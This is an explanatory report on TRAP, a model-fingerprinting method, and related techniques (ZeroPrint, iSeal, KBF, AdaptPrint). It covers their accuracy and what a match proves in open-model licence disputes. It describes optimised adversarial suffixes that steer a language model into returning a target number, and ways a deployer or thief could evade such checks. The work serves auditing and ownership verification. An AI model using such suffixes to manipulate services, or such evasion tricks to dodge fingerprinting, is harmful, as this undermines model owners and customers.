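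The study's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. TRAP scored 0.712, the highest of the four black-box methods tested. Two methods that inspect a model's weights directly scored above 0.99.

The AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would produce far too many false positives. When Shao and colleagues allowed only 1 per cent false positives, TRAP recognised 22.7 per cent of the derived models, the lowest share of the four black-box methods. Its overall accuracy was 82 per cent, but a method that always answered "no" would be right about 86 per cent of the time, because only about 14 per cent of the cases involve a derived model.

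TRAP did much better when the source was a chat model (AUC 0.776 to 0.889, with 0.840 for Llama-2-7B-chat) than when it was a raw pre-trained model (0.504 to 0.707). Shao and colleagues found the same weakness in the other black-box methods and suggest that models without instruction training give more random and varied answers. This weakness is also relevant to the results of Hu and colleagues, because both of their base models were raw pre-trained versions and TRAP relies on the model following instructions.

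TRAP's AUC also depended on how the model had been altered. It was 0.757 on unaltered chat models and 0.743 on quantized ones, so lower precision seems to preserve most of the response to the suffixes. It was 0.670 on models made by merging the weights of several others, 0.661 after training that adjusts only a small set of weights, and 0.619 after ordinary further training. It was 0.567 on distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's output. An owner could expect TRAP to identify many quantized copies but miss many retrained ones.

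Changes that left the weights alone reduced detection less than the original experiments might suggest. The AUC was 0.762 with role-playing system prompts, 0.728 with general-purpose ones, and 0.697 when the service added retrieved documents to the prompt. These scores pool chat models and pre-trained models as sources, so they do not isolate the effect of a system prompt on an exact copy. A model can also still rank above unrelated ones when a new system prompt disables most of the suffixes but a few still work, although a tester who sent only one suffix would probably have missed it.

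All these scores may understate what TRAP can do, because Shao and colleagues cut the search from 1,500 steps to 100 to save time. They say 100 steps were enough, but Gubri and colleagues had found that more steps gave more reliable suffixes, and Hu and colleagues saw detection with their own prompts rise from 91.1 to 94.4 per cent between 200 and 500 steps. The prompts used by Hu and colleagues have an easier goal than producing a whole number, so a short search probably hurts TRAP more. Nobody has run TRAP with all 1,500 steps on LeaFBench.

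*Reading Between the Lines* (ACM Web Conference, 2026) compares TRAP with a newer method called ZeroPrint on the same benchmark. Its scores for TRAP, including the standard deviations, are identical to those of Shao and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. The scores almost certainly come from the same measurements, so they add no independent evidence about TRAP.

ZeroPrint sends a service short programming tasks, changes a few words in each, and measures how the answers change. It needs no access to the source model's weights. Its AUC was 0.720, which is 0.008 higher than TRAP's and well within the variation between repeated runs of TRAP. The difference is clearer when only 1 per cent false positives are allowed, where ZeroPrint recognised 36.6 per cent of derived models using 200 queries per model.

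## What a result proves about licence compliance

If a service returns the target answer, the licence's terms determine whether its deployer has broken it. Licences for open models rarely forbid use outright. Instead they set conditions, mostly about who the deployer is or what the service is for.

The TRAP paper's main example is Llama 2. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) lets most people use, copy and modify the model, but a company with more than 700 million monthly active users must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, this condition counts users only in June 2023, the calendar month before Llama 2's release, so a company that grew past 700 million later does not need the separate licence. A company that receives Llama 2 from another licensee as part of a finished product does not need it either. Gubri and colleagues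 describe the condition more broadly, as a general limit on company size. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* keeps the threshold but ties the count to that version's release date.

The Llama 2 licence includes Meta's use policy, which forbids deception, including disinformation, fake reviews, impersonation and passing off the model's output as human writing. Gubri and colleagues report simpler terms for Vicuna and Microsoft's Orca-2, which allow only non-commercial use.

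The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, also sets conditions based on revenue. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Any commercial product that uses the model and has over 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither rule applies to internal use or to access through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

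An earlier version of the display rule came with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and readers soon disagreed about its meaning. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked an open-source licensing mailing list how to count monthly active users when the licence allows sublicensing, and whether cleaning a training dataset with Kimi counts as using the model.

A private model has no public licence, so its owner will suspect any outside service that runs it. The TRAP paper's example is Miqu. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Its prompt format matched that of Mistral's models, and some users guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. According to VentureBeat,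 he commented that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding the model's removal. Mistral, or anyone who had downloaded the leaked file, could have used TRAP to look for services running it, with the file as the reference model.

To prove a licence breach after a match, an accuser must show that the service runs the reference model, that the accuser owns that model, and that the licence does not allow this use.

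### Does the service run the model?

How much a match proves depends on how likely the service was to run the reference model in the first place. Suppose an owner tests 10,000 services, of which 100 run it. At the rates for Llama-2-7B-chat with four-digit targets (95.2 per cent true positives and 0.2 per cent false positives), about 95 of the 100 would match, and so would about 20 of the other 9,900. A service that matches would then have an 83 per cent chance (95/115) of running the reference model. If the other services all ran Guanaco-7B, which has a false positive rate of 1.0 per cent, about 99 of them would match, and the chance would fall to 49 per cent.

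The general rule is

odds after a match = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The ratio is 476 at a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent and about 95 at 1.0 per cent. An owner who has good reason to suspect a service starts from better odds. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the service runs the model, one match raises the probability to 99.8 per cent at the lower false positive rate and 99.0 per cent at the higher one.

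A second match from a different suffix multiplies the odds again if the two suffixes' errors are independent. With a starting probability of 1 in 100, two matches at the 0.2 per cent rate raise the odds to 476²/99, or about 2,300 to 1, which is a probability of over 99.9 per cent.

It is a little optimistic to treat the two errors as fully independent, because the 0.2 per cent is an average over five models, and only Guanaco-7B ever gave a match, at a rate of 1 per cent. If the innocent services were divided evenly among those five models, both suffixes would produce a false match in 0.2 × 0.01² = 0.002 per cent of cases. That is five times the figure for independent errors, and it lowers the probability after two matches to 99.8 per cent.

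Sending the same suffix twice adds much less evidence than sending two different ones, because a suffix that works once on an innocent service's model will probably work again. Ten matches from one suffix rule out a lucky random number, but the suffix may still work on models other than the one it was made for.

The tester should also decide in advance how many suffixes to send and how many matches count as a positive result. Otherwise, they can keep trying until something matches. Suppose the tester commits to ten suffixes and requires three matches. A service that doesn't run the reference model, with a false positive rate of 1.0 per cent for each suffix, would then test positive about once in 9,000 tests, if the errors are independent. A service that runs the reference model, but with a system prompt that cuts each suffix's success rate to 50 per cent, would still test positive 95 per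 cent of the time.

A match could also come from a quantized copy. Under strict BBIV, this is an error, but it matters less in a licence dispute because both Meta's and Moonshot's terms cover derivative works.

### Does the accuser own the model?

A TRAP match helps identify the model behind a service, but it is no evidence of who made that model. The tester needs the reference model's weights but doesn't have to own them. Anyone who downloads Llama 2 can optimise a suffix for it, get a match from a service and falsely claim that the service stole their model. Someone who has stolen a private model could make the same claim against its real owner.

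In *iSeal*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) list TRAP among the methods that lack "forgery resistance". They write that anyone with access to a model's interface can extract a fingerprint and falsely claim ownership. This partly overstates the risk for TRAP, because computing a real TRAP suffix requires the model's weights. But a dishonest accuser could send the service a request with a meaningless suffix, note the number it returns, and later pretend to have chosen that number in advance. A judge could prevent this by first taking a copy of the accuser's weights, then drawing the target number and supervising the computation of the suffix. This still would not expose an accuser who handed over someone else's weights.

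To prevent that, Xiong and colleagues propose registering the model before its release:

1. A registration authority picks a secret key for the owner and uses it to create an encoder, which scrambles text in a way that depends on the key.
2. The owner trains the model to recover certain texts from their scrambled versions.
3. In a dispute, a judge sends scrambled texts to the suspected service and measures how closely its answers resemble the originals.

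The key has 32 hexadecimal digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, so two owners will almost never receive the same one. Only the judge can start a check. The judge also manages the prompts, because a thief who learned them during one case could train the model to stop responding to them before the next case. In tests on 12 models, iSeal verified ownership every time despite more than ten kinds of attack.

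The scheme depends on an honest authority and an honest judge. Like a watermark, it must also be in place before release, so the owner of a model that is already released has to prove ownership by other means. This is usually easy for an openly released model. For example, Meta published Llama 2 under its own name on a known date. The developer of a leaked private model may need training records or a copy of the weights deposited with a third party before the leak.

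Several parties can also have rights in the same model. Mensch said that Mistral had retrained the Miqu model from Llama 2. Under the Llama 2 licence, developers own their modifications and Meta keeps its rights in the original.

### Does the use break the licence?

Even if the service runs a model the accuser owns, the deployer may be allowed to use it. The number in the answer doesn't show how many users the service has, what the service is for, or whether the owner gave permission.

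Non-commercial terms are the easiest to check. If a service charges money and runs Vicuna, the model's owner only has to find out whether the service has separate permission. To check Llama 2's user threshold, the owner needs the company's user numbers for June 2023. To check Kimi K3's terms, the owner needs revenue figures and must know where the deployer gets the model. The source matters because, under Moonshot AI's terms, a company that only relays requests to a model hosted by someone else is not selling a model as a service, but its answers would match just as well as the host's.

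Proving deceptive use requires evidence of what the service does with the model. Gubri and colleagues mention a network of social media bots that used ChatGPT to promote suspicious websites and post harmful comments. The posts themselves would be the main evidence of deception. TRAP could at most identify the model that wrote them, and only if the bots answered the tester's messages.

A case from March 2026 shows that a correct identification need not reveal a licence breach. The coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot wrote that Cursor had access to the model through the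 hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership", which nobody could have learned by questioning the model.

Neither the TRAP paper nor Parameter Lab's code page describes any use of the method in a real dispute. With Miqu and Composer 2, users noticed clues to the model's origin, and a company then confirmed it.

### What a failed match means

A service may still run the reference model even if it does not return the target. The more often the suffix would work on the reference model under that service's settings, the more a failed match should lower suspicion, but the tester usually doesn't know how often that is.

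Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a service runs the reference model. If the suffix works 95.2 per cent of the time, a failed match lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. But some system prompts stop many suffixes from working. If the service's system prompt cut the success rate to 20 per cent, a failed match would lower the chance only to 44 per cent. A refusal, or an answer without a number, is better recorded as inconclusive than as a "no".

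Derived models are another reason for caution, because TRAP misses many models that have had further training, and these still fall within a licence whose terms cover derivative works. Composer 2 would probably have been hard to identify. According to eWeek, Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

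Gubri and colleagues also accept that a deployer could screen out unnatural-looking prompts. Several failed matches with different suffixes are better evidence than one, but they can all have the same cause, such as a system prompt that forbids off-topic requests.

### Who can run the test

Anyone can compute a suffix for an open-weight model, including a journalist, a regulator or a competitor. Parameter Lab has released its code and the suffixes from its experiments. The main obstacle is the size of some models. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to a July post by Willison (2026), and optimising a suffix for a model that large would require a cluster of machines.

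Only someone who holds a closed model's weights can compute a suffix for it. The owner could give finished suffixes to an outside auditor without handing over the model, but customers cannot make their own. This matters to customers who buy access through a reseller, because the reseller can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a check for these customers that needs only the official interface and the reseller's. It queries the official model for obscure numerical facts and stores the answers that stay the same under different settings, even if they are wrong. It then repeats those questions to the official model, to measure how often its new answers differ from the stored ones, and puts the same questions to the reseller. If the reseller's answers differ significantly more often, the verdict is "different".

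In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was from the same price tier or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. That is too few trials to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 21 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Another 30 such comparisons, with varied settings on five of the models, also produced no false alarms. Fang and colleagues then checked 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and found seven that were inconsistent with the official model. A check of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

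KBF assumes that the reseller is honest and tests for evidence of a difference. A verdict of "same" means only that the test found too few discrepancies to reject that assumption. An owner who wants to prove unlicensed use needs positive evidence that two models are the same, which a TRAP match provides but KBF does not.

*AdaptPrint* is closer to the owner's problem and lists licence auditing as one of its uses. It writes questions suited to the service's subject, such as medical questions for a medical assistant, and puts them to the service. Candidate models then answer the same questions, continue the service's answers and respond to follow-up questions about them. The likely match is the candidate whose responses are most similar to the service's. With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, the first choice was correct 80.6 per cent of the time, and the right model was among the top three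 90.3 per cent of the time.

AdaptPrint is wrong about one time in five, which is too often to support an accusation, but an owner could use it to choose which services to test with TRAP. If a service starts with an 80.6 per cent probability of running the reference model, a single TRAP match raises that to 99.7 per cent, even at Guanaco-7B's false positive rate. This assumes that the hidden model is among the candidates and that the two methods make independent errors.
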